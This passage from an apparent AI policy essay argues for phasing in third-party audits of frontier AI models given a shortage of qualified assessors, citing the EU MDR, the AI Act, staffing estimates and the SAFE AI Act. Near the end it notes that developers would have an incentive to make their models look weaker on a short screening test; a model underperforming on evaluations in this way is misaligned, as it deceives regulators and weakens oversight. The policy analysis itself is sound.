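Raising the pass mark from 6 to 8 keeps out most of the weak bodies but also excludes nearly six competent ones. Doubling the length of the test keeps out almost as many weak bodies and excludes fewer than two competent ones. A government that is short of assessors therefore gains more from measuring skill well than from raising the pass mark. If degrees or years of experience are only loosely related to skill, requiring them excludes able people without reliably excluding poor assessors.

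Timing matters as much as the standard. In its comments on an OpenAI policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the blueprint's list of duties is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, a company can't meet a duty to undergo a third-party audit until there are auditors and a standard for them to audit against.

The EU applied the full Medical Device Regulation (MDR) standard almost everywhere at once and had to postpone its deadlines. The AI Act gives some existing notified bodies temporary permission to work, and a government may keep extending that permission if too few bodies qualify. The EU's code for general-purpose models avoids delay by excusing developers that cannot find a qualified assessor, but this lets those developers benefit from the shortage.

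A better-supported course is to apply a high standard to a small part of the field and extend it as more assessors qualify. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels work partly like this, with more demanding audits for the leading companies. On the same assumptions as before, a regime that began with three developers and only two areas, hacking and biological risks, would need about 87 staff, including about 61 specialists. That is fewer staff than AISI already employs. Governments could increase demand gradually by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy, starting with defence and health.

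This would leave some developers unassessed, and one of them might release the most dangerous model of the year. The regime could guard against that by choosing models by ability rather than company size. A short public test would identify models close to the frontier, which would then undergo full assessment. Developers would have an incentive to make their models look weaker on that test, so the public body would need enough skill to notice.

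The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous AI almost immediately but delay most other measures for 18 months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about fourteenfold in that time, so waiting until then to begin assessment would be risky. But 18 months would be long enough to recruit a first team of 61 specialists, if the team started with the few companies and risks that existing assessors already know how to test.
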